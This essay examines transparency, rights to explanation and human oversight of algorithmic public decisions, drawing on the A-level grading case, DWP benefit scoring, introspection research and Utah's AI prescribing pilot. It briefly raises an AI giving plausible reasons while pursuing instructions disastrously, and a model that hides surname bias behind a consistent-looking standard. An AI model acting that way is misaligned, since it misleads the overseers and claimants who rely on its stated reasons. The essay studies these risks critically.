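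The public condemned the algorithm used to grade A-levels in England in 2020 because it favoured private schools. Once the government had explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages, people could trace that advantage to particular choices. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned. Pamuk concludes that authorities owe the public a "system-level justification", a defence of what a system is for, what its designers told it to optimise, and who gains and loses from it.

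Lazar already asks for some of this, since he says that designing a system involves many value judgements and that explanations must reveal them. Pamuk adds that citizens should settle the standards for evaluating those judgements through political argument, because existing law may not address a new way of distributing advantages. Disclosure alone does not start that argument. Allegheny County published a great deal about its child-welfare tool and commissioned outside evaluations, and researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased. According to Pamuk, county officials never defended their choices in a public forum accessible to the affected families.

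### Reasons for each decision

Officials and courts apply laws that somebody else has made, and one version of the publicity argument starts from this. It includes the judge whom Jebari imagines convicting on a coin toss, and it draws on the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea that people need to be able to see that the state treats them as equals:

1. Officials and judges have authority because they carry out what a democratic legislature has decided.
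2. Citizens can tell whether they do so only if each decision rests on accessible reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case.
3. A decision that a machine-learning system determines rests on a person's statistical resemblance to other people, and often nobody can say what the resemblance is.
4. So such a decision is not democratically legitimate.

A glass-box system solves only half of this problem. The authority can tell the claimant that a late report and an income mismatch make her resemble people who were overpaid in the past. That explanation is accessible, but it does not establish what she earned in March. If the authority used her score to decide what she owed, the argument would apply against the two-fact equation as well as the neural network. To satisfy the argument, the authority would have to give reasons specific to her case, as a good statement of reasons does.

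The demand for an explanation is too strong if it applies to every official act. An authority checks claims to find out who was overpaid, so it cannot have proof of overpayment before it chooses whom to check. If it chose by lottery, it would have no reason specific to the claimant, and few people think random tax audits are illegitimate. Officials also take some steps that nobody expects them to explain. An official who compares a claimant's face with a passport photo need not say how they recognised the claimant, so the claimant loses no explanation if a machine does the same job.

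Defenders of the argument accept much of this and adopt a weaker condition. On this view, not every decision needs accessible reasons of its own, provided that the institutions around the system supply them. Citizens must be able to see and judge the reasons for introducing the system, and appeal bodies must decide cases without machine learning. This condition seems right when a system chooses which claims to check. It is riskier when a system refuses or reclaims a benefit, because a claimant who never appeals might never receive a reason specific to her case.

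### Explanations that people can use

The claimant herself is at the centre of Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*. One of its examples is a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify weak teachers. The model was complex and a private company owned it, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh argues that they had a right to know:

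1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide them at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

Informed self-advocacy includes people's ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Whether people can avoid a hierarchy matters because some hierarchies do a lot of good, and explaining everything to everyone would be expensive. If the claimant needs help with her rent, she cannot avoid this hierarchy.

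An explanation could help her in each of these ways. If she learns that late reports raise scores, she can report her next change of hours at once. If she learns that her own file contains a late report, she can look for the receipt that shows the clerk typed the wrong date. She can also join other tenants in arguing that lateness should not count, perhaps because the reporting website keeps crashing. Vredenburgh would give her both a causal explanation of the outcome and a normative one, which sets out the reasons in favour of it. Both would refer to the rules behind the decision. Experts would help to provide the explanations free of charge, which would partly address the problem of cost.

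Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right, because an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to obtain or a poor way of getting what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. They might say that the claimant doesn't need an explanation, because if she was paid correctly, she can clear herself with her payslips whether or not anyone tells her about the late report.

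They will clear her of this accusation, but the wrong date will still be in her file. DWP scores every live claim each month, and under a system like that the same error could get her flagged repeatedly. An explanation would let her stop this, but so might a printout of her file. If the file held two facts, or even eleven, she could spot the wrong date without knowing how much weight it carried. The case for an explanation grows stronger as the file grows longer, because somebody with hundreds of entries to check needs to know which ones made a difference. That supports a right to an explanation for people facing complicated systems better than it supports one for everybody.

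Pamuk worries instead about explanations that tell people what to change. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as turning up to appointments on time, giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents could hardly refuse, and they would have no way to ask why moving would make the child safer. The explanation would help them keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over how they live.

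The objection is stronger against bare instructions than against Vredenburgh's proposal, since parents who knew the rule and the reasons for it could dispute both. It does show that a counterfactual explanation alone would not be enough. Her argument requires a faithful explanation for the individual, because a claimant who adapts to a false one wastes her effort. A glass-box system is the easiest way to provide this, though it is not strictly necessary.

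### Whether a justification is enough

Some philosophers think that people who ask for transparency are asking for the wrong thing. Their argument applies to systems that make recommendations to a human official:

1. What people need to know about a decision is whether it is right by the standards that apply to it.
2. A system's inner workings seldom reveal this, because systems mostly rely on stand-ins for the facts that make a decision right.
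3. A good justification does reveal it, and gives people something to check, plan around and contest.
4. So an authority that can justify its decisions has no further need for a transparent system.

The point about stand-ins is a good one. Suppose that a system gives people higher scores for missing phone calls from the benefits office. With complete transparency, a claimant would learn that missed calls raised her score, but not whether she was overpaid. She might start answering the phone, when the law requires her to report her income. A letter that set out the rule and her payslips would be more useful, even if neither had affected the score.

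An authority can give good reasons for each decision and still be biased, for example if it investigates only foreign nationals. Defenders of justifiability answer that auditors should compare the reasons given in many similar cases and look for inconsistencies. They add that reading the model would not rule out bias either, because a model with no variable for nationality can still treat nationalities differently by using postcodes or surnames.

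They are right that auditors need to look at patterns of results whichever kind of system an authority uses. But comparing justifications works only where everyone receives one. An authority that decides on benefit applications has to answer every applicant, but when it chooses whom to investigate, the people it leaves alone get no letter, so auditors would have nothing to compare with the letters to foreign nationals. They would need records of everyone the system scored, which are information about the system and not a justification of any one decision.

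Lazar has a more basic objection. A justification shows that power served a good purpose, but not how the authority reached the decision or whether it had the right to make it. A debt can be correct even if the system that found it ran on data the authority had no permission to use. The argument for justifiability is therefore strongest as an account of what an authority owes a claimant when it tells her that she must repay money. If the argument holds, the authority must give her sound reasons that apply to her case, but needs neither a glass-box system nor a faithful explanation. The argument does not show that the authority owes everyone else only those reasons.

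### Publishing the design

The public could instead judge the system as a whole. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm as one might explain a chair, by what its makers wanted it to do and how well it does it. A list of the features behind one decision cannot show whether it is right to judge people by those features at all. Under design publicity, an authority publishes four kinds of fact about the system, which would look something like this for the housing-benefit model:

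| What the authority publishes | For the housing-benefit model |
|---|---|
| The goal, and why it is worth pursuing | To find claims where benefit should fall or stop, with a reason for ignoring people who receive too little |
| How designers turned the goal into mathematics | The expected reduction, which raises the scores of people with large awards |
| How well the system does, and how its designers tested it | The share of checked claims that were wrong, for different groups of claimants |
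| Proof that it applies the same rules to everyone | A record of the model in use, with notice of every change |

All of this is meant to expose the authority's choices to criticism, and it need not prove that they were good. Loi and colleagues imagine a football stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The supplier declares that it counts letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. Security experts would surely object, and could do so without understanding how the software recognises a face.

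The argument behind the proposal runs as follows:

1. A decision is justified if it results from the consistent use of a justified system.
2. A system is justified if it pursues worthwhile goals, translates them defensibly into mathematics and achieves them well enough.
3. The public can judge this only if the authority publishes those facts.
4. So the authority must publish them, but it need not reveal the system's inner logic.

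The first premise adapts John Rawls's idea that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions. By this premise, an authority can be justified in making a decision that turns out to be wrong. Someone the system wrongly flags may ask why the authority could not make an exception for her. Loi and colleagues compare such an exception to a hospital allocating scarce treatment by lottery and then skipping the lottery for the head physician's son. An exception for one person would be unfair to the rest, and if everyone who asked could have one, the system would no longer serve its purpose.

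This is a good answer to someone who was unlucky, but not to the claimant whose file contains the wrong date. The system treated her consistently but relied on a false record, and nothing in the table would help her discover that. Loi and colleagues excuse mistakes when the information that would prevent them does not exist, costs too much or is wrong to collect. None of these excuses applies if the claimant has a receipt at home showing the correct date. By their own reasoning, the authority should let her see and correct her data, and design publicity needs an appeal process alongside it.

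Karlan and Kugelberg also reject a right to explanations of whole systems. They argue that such a right demands more justification for automated decisions than people ask for in similar areas of science policy. But design publicity resembles what drug regulators already require. Before they approve a medicine, they expect the company to state what it is for and to produce test results, whether or not anyone understands exactly how it works.

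Danaher would still find this incomplete, because citizens could know a system's goal and error rate without knowing which factors it relies on. The housing-benefit scheme has roughly the opposite problem. DWP's guidance gives the factors and the formula, but the public learned how often the flags were right only because a campaign group obtained the data.

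## Whether human officials are easier to explain

Suppose a caseworker, rather than an algorithm, had picked the claimant's file out of a pile. If she asked him why, he would probably mention the late report. She could not tell whether he had noticed the report or her surname, and he might not know either. Some philosophers conclude that critics of black-box systems are demanding a reliable account of the reasons for a decision, which human officials never gave them either.

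### The charge of a double standard

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, attributes the argument to Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019). Applied to public authorities, it goes like this:

1. Officials often don't know what moved them, and some of the reasons they give are rationalisations.
2. Citizens and courts accept officials' decisions anyway, as long as the stated reasons are good.
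3. A black-box system can come with reasons of the same kind, such as a list of the facts that counted most.
4. Whatever is good enough from a person is good enough from a machine that makes the same decision.
5. So it is a mistake to demand more transparency from the machine.

The second premise depends on the law requiring officials to give the legal grounds for their decisions, but not the causes. Someone who accepts the conclusion can still support a right to an explanation, and can want closer scrutiny of decisions to jail people than of decisions about parking permits. The objection is only to basing the level of scrutiny on whether a person or a machine decides.

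Researchers quoted in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, argue that a ban on inexplicable systems could leave people with worse decisions from officials who are no easier to explain. They write of human decision-makers "that we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine points out that their argument depends on the algorithm being more accurate. In Verfassungsblog, the Copenhagen scholars who want machines to meet the human standard of reason-giving limit their proposal to routine written cases, such as land use and consumer complaints, and accept that many other decisions need a higher standard.

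### How well people know their own reasons

The first premise goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, in which Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that when people explain themselves, they mostly name whatever cause seems plausible. In one experiment they reviewed, people wrote essays against their own views under conditions that changed their opinions. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones.

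On this theory, people explain themselves correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A caseworker who refuses a claim because a payslip is missing will correctly give that as his reason. If he refuses it because the tone of the claimant's letter irritated him, he may still cite the missing payslip.

In choice-blindness experiments, a researcher shows someone two photographs of faces and asks which is more attractive. The researcher then uses sleight of hand to present the rejected photograph and asks why the person chose it. In the first such study, people objected to only 13 percent of the switches, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). A replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had a similar detection rate of 16.9 percent. In *How Something Can Be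 Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared the reasons people gave for switched photographs with their reasons for real choices and found very few differences.

The basic result has therefore held up better than its interpretation. Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice the switch and keep quiet. They ran a computer version with 64 participants, measured their pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked them to pick out the switched trials. With colour photographs, participants objected to 56 percent of the switches and later identified about 83 percent of those they had let pass. Their pupils had widened even when they said nothing. With black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original experiment, they later identified only 29 percent of the switches they had let pass. Some people in the earlier studies probably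 noticed the switch too, but a computer task cannot show how many notice one made by a card trick.

Ten participants never objected to a switched colour photograph, and eight of them said they had simply made a case for the picture in front of them. Their account casts less doubt on people's ability to know their own reasons, but it doesn't help claimants much, because an official who knowingly gives a reason other than his real one is no more transparent than an official who believes the wrong reason himself.

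*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against the first premise. Across five studies with 1,144 participants, some people made 100 choices between homes or between films that differed in nine ways, then rated how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films (1 would be a perfect match). For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44. Other participants saw the same choices and earned money for guessing the weights, but they guessed less accurately, so the choosers probably knew something that their behaviour did not reveal.

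But the participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they had little reason to hide a preference for a large kitchen. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* examined 2,674 choices among schools and found that parents were somewhat worse at describing how they chose. In 18 percent of the choices, the weights parents said they used would have led to a different school than the weights their choices revealed.

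*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection look for the wrong kind of self-knowledge. It disputes their reading of Nisbett and Wilson's best-known example, in which shoppers compared identical stockings, tended to prefer the pair on the right, and did not mention its position. A shopper might know how she made up her mind without knowing what had biased her. This may answer the sceptics, but a claimant who suspects prejudice wants to know whether the official was biased.

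### Officials who decide the same case twice

*Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami, 2001) studied how English magistrates decided whether to release defendants on bail. A simple rule that checked a few facts and then relied on one of them predicted their decisions better than formulas that weighed many facts. For some magistrates, that fact was not among those listed in the law on bail, and they did not report such unlisted facts as influential.

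The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic* describes a test in which more than 80 magistrates from 44 courts received 27 invented cases, plus copies of seven of them with only the name changed. The magistrates were highly confident in their decisions, but about two-thirds of them contradicted themselves at least once.

The result may be less bad than it sounds. A magistrate who decides any one pair consistently 85 percent of the time has only a 32 percent chance (0.85⁷) of deciding all seven consistently. Still, a 15 percent chance of a different decision on the same facts is high when the decision could mean jail. The logistic equation that scored the claimant always produces the same score from the same facts. The study is 25 years old and used cases on paper, so it would be rash to apply its figures to a benefits office today.

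The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument. People can often report the facts they deliberately weigh, but they are less reliable about influences they did not notice or would not admit to, which are the ones a claimant would most want to challenge. Young's tests with hints showed a similar gap in language models. The experiments on people and models used tasks too different to show whether officials or models explain their decisions more faithfully. But if officials are unreliable in this way, the argument depends on its fourth premise, that the same standard should apply to both.

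### Why the same standard might not fit both

Defenders of a double standard start from a principle that their opponents accept, which is that authorities should make decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. An authority can log what a model does, test it on altered files and change its design, but it cannot do the same to a caseworker's brain. Under the principle, an authority that uses a model must therefore do more to be transparent. It is also more responsible for the model than for a caseworker's brain, because people chose how to build the model. These arguments create only a presumption in favour of the double standard, and a large enough loss of accuracy could outweigh it.

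Everyday reasons can also miss a fault. In 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a bad sensor reading led its software to push the nose down. One could say the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply, but to prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that it relied on a single sensor. Similarly, an agency could correctly tell a claimant in a letter that she was flagged because of an income mismatch, without identifying the fault in a data feed that counted some wages twice.

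The defenders also challenge the third premise by arguing that not every black-box system has reasons to give. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test that it makes sense to attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps predict what the system will do. A neural network might rely on a product of savings, age and length of tenancy that matches no belief anyone could put into words. A letter citing "your savings" might then fit one claimant's case but mislead the next claimant. This is a good objection to presenting such a letter as the system's general policy, but it does not rule out a counterfactual explanation of a single case.

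Hill objects that people and machines are opaque in different ways. Human prejudices are fairly stable and similar from person to person, so others have learned what to look for. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, change quickly, and may discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to check. Hill also discusses the fear that an AI system might pursue its instructions in a disastrous way that no person would choose, while giving plausible reasons throughout.

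This argument applies better to AI systems as a class than to any one of them. Once its designers stop updating it, a model is more stable than the magistrates were, all of whom departed from the majority's decision in some cases. But an authority that buys a new kind of system has no long experience of how it fails, and can't get that experience from reasons that merely sound human.

Another reply is that giving a reason commits a person to it. Suppose the caseworker reacted to the claimant's surname but sincerely says he picked her file because of the late report. If he ignores the next three late reports, a colleague can ask him why. To avoid that, he will tend to act on his stated reason in future, so an explanation that was false when he gave it becomes a better guide to what he does. Philosophers call this mindshaping. A separate explanation method such as LIME does not change how the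 black box makes decisions. If LIME attributes a decision to age when the black box relied on ethnicity, the black box will go on relying on ethnicity until a person discovers the mistake.

The evidence that such commitments last is mixed. In some choice-blindness experiments, people later preferred the photograph they had been tricked into defending, and in one about politics the change in their views lasted for a week. In the Singapore study, the effect lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks. Supporters of the reply also note that people rarely accuse each other of inconsistency, and infer that people mostly keep to their stated reasons. But a researcher discovered the magistrates' inconsistency by sending them the same cases twice. A caseworker may never be accused of inconsistency if nobody compares his files. Even if he keeps to his stated reason, the claimant has not learned why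 he opened her file.

Officials can at least answer questions, and good questioning seems to help. In the usual photograph experiment, people detected about 20 percent of the switches. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), some participants detected 80 percent after an expert guided them through describing how they had chosen. An official defending a decision at a hearing months later would probably be less forthcoming.

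An authority can also discipline an official who lies. Supporters of the double-standard argument answer that machines, unlike people, cannot be tempted and so do not need the threat of punishment. But this leaves out the people who choose a system and keep it running. Two officials, for example, misled others about the Robodebt scheme. To hold such people responsible, investigators must find out what the system did and what its users knew. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls for "justification to an extent" rather than full transparency, so that people who rely on an AI system can explain the decisions they base on it.

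Finally, a caseworker's bad habit affects only his own files, while a flaw in DWP's model could affect the score of every live housing-benefit claim. Supporters of a single standard reply that a minister or a supreme court can also affect everyone, so the stakes should set the standard. That is fair, but it undermines their conclusion, because a minister who changed the benefit rules for the whole country would have to publish them and defend them in parliament. The brief reasons a caseworker might give would not be enough. If a model functions as a regulation, the authority owes the public more than a caseworker's reasons, and asking for more is not a double standard.

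### A language model that keeps to its stated rule

Several of these replies assume that one program decides and another explains. Suppose instead that the same language model selects claims for checking and explains its selections. It writes to a claimant that it flagged her because she reported a change 90 days late, and that it flags every report more than 60 days late. She asks whether it would have flagged her at 50 days, and it answers no. Auditors run 10,000 files through the model and find that it follows the rule every time.

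The reply about commitment was that a stated reason would govern later cases. This no longer separates officials from machines, because the model's stated reason does so here too. The authority could ensure this by including the rule in the model's instructions for every file, whether or not the model feels bound by what it wrote. Officials also lose their advantage in answering questions. The authority can check the model's answer about 50 days by changing the date and running the file again, which it cannot do with a caseworker who remembers the original.

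Under a rule this simple, the claimant's surname cannot affect the decision. But the authority could hand-code such a rule and would not need a language model. It would want one for questions that no simple rule settles, such as whether illness excused a late report. On such questions, the model could give a sensible standard and appear to apply it consistently, yet accept excuses more readily from people with some surnames than others. Auditors would have to swap the surnames and compare the results to detect this.

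They could do that cheaply for thousands of files, so the argument that authorities should disclose more where they can find out more still holds and is, if anything, stronger. Hill's objection holds in part. The test makes this version of the model predictable, but the supplier may replace it next month with one that behaves differently. The model's fluent answers do not reduce its reach or make it something an authority can punish, so people still have to answer for it.

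The double-standard argument is strongest when applied to the letter sent to the claimant. She can reasonably expect the same from a model's decision as from a conscientious caseworker's, namely true reasons that she can check and dispute. The argument does not excuse the authority from testing the model, recording which version it used and publishing what the surname test found.

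## The argument that better systems need less human control

An authority that tests its model thoroughly may find that the model makes fewer mistakes than its officials do. It then has to decide whether officials should keep checking the model's work. According to the argument from better performance, they should not:

1. Human control is worth having only because of the errors it prevents.
2. Some systems will make fewer errors than officials.
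3. People who interfere with such a system will add more errors than they remove.
4. So human control over such a system loses its justification.

Someone could hold this view out of concern for claimants. If an official's check is more likely to cost a claimant her rent than to save it, she gains nothing when the authority insists on involving a person.

Premise 1 is a moral claim, examined in the section on reasons for human control that do not depend on accuracy. Premise 2 is examined in the section on how to tell whether a system decides better than officials. Premise 3 depends on how reviewers behave in practice, and the evidence on that is in the section on whether human review improves a reliable system's decisions. Simple arithmetic also bears on premise 3 and shows that the conclusion is too broad.

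### Deferring to those who know best

The argument has an older relative in political philosophy. David Estlund set out a case for "epistocracy", rule by the people who know best, in order to resist it. Danaher presents it in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and they are a standard for judging whether public decision-making is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at knowing what those outcomes are and how to reach them.
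3. If such people exist, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the power.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite holds power.

Estlund replies that a government must be able to justify itself in terms its citizens can accept. This is also an objection to premise 1 of the argument from better performance.

Danaher borrows a point from the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen: the elite might know best about only one kind of decision, and only for a while, so it need not be a fixed class of clever people. An algorithm could therefore take the group's place. Anyone who prefers a scoring system because it finds wrong payments more reliably than caseworkers do is reasoning this way.

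However, Estlund's elite would take power from voters, while a benefits system takes over work from unelected officials, whom the authority hired partly for their competence. Parliament could still decide who deserves a benefit and what counts as an error. That makes the argument from better performance easier to accept than epistocracy, but it also means the argument gives no reason to let a system choose its own goals.

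Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, makes a similar argument about company boards. He imagines a firm whose tax software reads new tax rules and updates its own advice. He thinks that if the software is better than human tax specialists, the directors could do their duty without paying specialists to check its revisions, just as nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand. The directors would only have to make sure the software stayed better than people, perhaps just by checking that someone had installed the latest version.

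Installing an update does not show that the new version is better than a specialist, or even better than the old version. To find out, the firm would need specialists who still worked through some cases themselves. A calculator is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can try it on sums with known answers. A benefits authority often learns the right answer only when someone goes through the payslips. A customer who distrusts the tax firm can also go elsewhere, which a benefit claimant cannot do.

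### The better-than-human threshold

Some researchers also argue, based on studies of pilots, drivers and industrial plant operators, that an authority should generally not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless the algorithm is significantly better than people at the task. They worry about automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. It affects experts as much as novices, and training does little to prevent it.

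Complacency is most dangerous when a system is good but not good enough. If a system were wrong in one case out of three, officials would soon learn to check everything. If it were wrong once in 100,000 cases, it would hardly matter if they didn't check. But if it were wrong once in 50 cases, an official might see 49 correct answers in a row and barely look at the next one. On this view, complacency stops mattering once a system passes the threshold, because people lose little by deferring to it.

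The researchers allow an exception for tools that are plainly imperfect. Such a tool does not make officials complacent, and it may be useful if it draws on information that they could not process themselves. For example, a program might use a huge number of past cases to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and a parole board could treat the estimate somewhat like the evidence of an expert witness. The researchers still urge great caution, because if the tool gradually improves, officials may come to trust it more than they should without noticing the change.

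They also propose dividing a decision into smaller tasks. At a border, a machine can compare a traveller's face with her passport while officers question people and dogs search for drugs. Each task goes to whichever of them does it best. Officers do not intervene in the machine's task, and in some cases they might not even see its output. The machine still has to pass the threshold for its own task, or somebody would need to watch it and the problem would return. But it is easier to build a nearly faultless tool for a small task than for a whole decision.

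New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public body that pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, planned a system along these lines in 2018. The corporation handled about two million claims a year and accepted about 96 percent of them. The system would check that a claim was complete, identify the type of accident, and then use models built from 12 million past claims to estimate how likely the claim was to merit acceptance and how complex it was. It could approve a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, but it could not refuse any claim. Staff would decide every claim it did not approve.

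With this design, no claimant can lose compensation through the machine's decision alone, but she might still lose it if a member of staff becomes suspicious because the machine did not approve her claim. The design also suits some tasks better than others. DWP's housing-benefit model looks for claims where the benefit should fall or stop, so it would be useless if it were only allowed to help claimants.

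The threshold is less clear than it sounds, because its defenders sometimes describe it as being significantly better than people and sometimes as being nearly perfect. One program they cite as arguably approaching it predicted 75 percent of US Supreme Court rulings correctly, compared with 60 percent for a group of legal experts. A benefits system with the same record would be wrong in one case out of four, so its officials' complacency would matter a great deal.

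### The break-even point

Whether review helps depends on the reviewers as well as the system. Let e be the share of cases that the system gets wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share c of those errors, but they also wrongly overturn a share w of the correct outputs. The gain from review is c × e, the loss is w × (1 − e), and review improves the results only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

The two sides are equal when

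e = w ÷ (c + w)

Suppose reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly overturn 1 percent of the correct outputs. Then the break-even error rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or just under 2 percent. In 10,000 cases, these reviewers would have the following effect:

| System's error rate | Errors made | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Net change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 95 | +155 |
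| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | +2 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | −49 |

At an error rate of 2 percent, the authority carries out 10,000 reviews for a net gain of two correct decisions. If each review takes ten minutes, that is more than 1,600 hours of work. At an error rate of 1 percent, review makes the results worse. Even if the system made no mistakes, these reviewers would change 1 percent of its decisions from right to wrong.

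So premise 3 can be true, but it does not follow from premise 2, because the formula does not include the error rate of officials working alone. Suppose they get 10 percent of cases wrong. A system that gets 5 percent wrong makes half as many errors, but review would still reduce its error rate to about 3.5 percent. Reviewers can improve a system that is more accurate than they are because they overturn an output only when something looks clearly wrong.

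The two premises coincide in one situation, when the decision is a simple yes or no and reviewers ignore the system's answer and substitute their own. If they are wrong in a share h of cases, whether or not the system was right, they correct 1 − h of its errors and spoil h of its correct outputs. The break-even point is then h ÷ (1 − h + h), which is just h, so these reviewers help only if the system errs more often than they do. People who find it obvious that a better system needs no review may be assuming that reviewers work this way.

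The formula also distinguishes useless review from harmful review, which are easy to confuse. A complacent reviewer who approves everything has a c and a w of zero, so he changes nothing and costs only his salary. A reviewer makes a system worse only by interfering badly. An authority that observes its officials approving nearly every output therefore has some evidence that review is useless, but none for premise 3, that review is harmful.

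Some errors can also do more harm than others. Suppose officials review only the system's decisions to stop a benefit, and 1 percent of those decisions are wrong. In 10,000 cases, the reviewers save 50 people from wrongly losing their money and let 99 overpayments continue. If wrongly losing one's rent money is five times as bad as an overpayment that continues for a while, the reviewers prevent 250 units of harm and cause 99. With the same error rates as before, they are now worth having, and would be until the system's error rate fell to about 0.4 percent. The figure of five is invented, but the authority would have to choose some figure, even if it chose to count all errors equally.

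The values of c and w vary from task to task. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, Dowding and Taylor (2024) cite a study in which people made a lie-detection system less accurate by overruling it, and another in which combining dermatologists' judgements with a neural network's improved the classification of suspected skin cancers. They add that some decisions matter too little to be worth anyone's time, even if a person would improve them. That is reasonable when the person who saves the time also bears the risk, and Dowding and Taylor limit their paper to harms that fall on an algorithm's own users. But when a benefits authority saves money by ending human review, claimants bear the errors.

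### Why appeals survive the argument

The calculation assumes that officials review every case. In an appeals process, they review only the decisions that claimants choose to contest, and claimants often have information that the system lacks. If a claimant has a receipt showing that she filed a report on time, but the authority recorded it as late, she has a reason to appeal that most correctly assessed people lack. Errors should therefore be more common among appeals than among all decisions.

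The system with a 1 percent error rate makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If 300 people appeal and the system was wrong about 60 of them, or 20 percent, reviewers no better than before would correct 30 of those errors and wrongly overturn 1 percent of the other 240 decisions, which is two or three. Reviewing only these 300 cases produces a net gain of about 28 correct decisions, whereas having the same reviewers check all 10,000 produced a net loss of 49. In practice the reviewers might do better, since claimants can bring evidence that was never in their files.

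The arithmetic is therefore a reason to stop reviewing every case, but not to abolish appeals. An authority could use the same reasoning to justify keeping review for cases where the system is unsure or has a record of mistakes. Appeals alone do not catch every error, and in the example 40 people with wrong decisions never appealed. Because opacity can keep people from appealing, it matters more once an authority has given up case review.

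The argument does not remove the need for system supervision either. An authority can rely on the formula only if it knows e, c and w, so somebody has to measure them and keep measuring as claimants' circumstances and the software change. Supervisors can also fix errors in bulk. If a data feed counts some wages twice, case reviewers have to catch the mistake in every file, but a supervisor who spots the pattern can stop it at once.

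### Withdrawing control in stages

An authority can reduce human checks gradually. Utah is trying this in medicine with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. Subscriptions start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system examines photographs of the patient's face and clinical data, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. It does not treat severe acne.

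ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. In the last stage, a physician checks only a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

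In the terms used for public algorithms, the pilot begins with case review and ends with system supervision. The daily checks fall between the two, since a physician may find a mistake only after the patient has the prescription. That may be tolerable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using, but it would be less so for a decision to stop someone's benefit the day before her rent is due.

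The pilot is a licensed medical service, not an administrative decision. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes certain rules for the company for twelve months but expressly does not endorse its technology. The company is responsible for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for harm from the system's outputs. Patients choose to sign up and, like the company, want their acne to clear, whereas a claimant under investigation has not chosen the system and the authority may want to recover money from her. An authority could copy the pilot's stages, but it could not assume that claimants had accepted the risk as Nolla's patients have.

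Utah may also stop counting the later checks as review. On 24 November 2026, the state's AI policy office published a draft law on AI in medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that under the draft, "meaningful review" requires a licensed clinician to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not qualify. The draft would still allow systems without meaningful review if they operated under a temporary agreement with the state, as Nolla's does, but whoever controlled such a system could then face a malpractice claim, as a doctor can.

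### What should trigger each stage

Moving to the next stage after a set number of patients is easy to administer, but the number alone does not show how well the system is doing. A hundred patients are also too few to reveal much. If the system prescribed wrongly for 2 percent of patients, there would still be a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of no errors among the first 100. Five hundred patients without an error would be much better evidence, because that would be extremely unlikely with a 2 percent error rate. But even 500 patients would probably not reveal a serious reaction that affects one person in 1,000.

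These figures are correct only if the physician notices every error. If she notices only half, a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time will seem to be wrong 1 percent of the time, and the authority may withdraw her because the system looks safer than it is.

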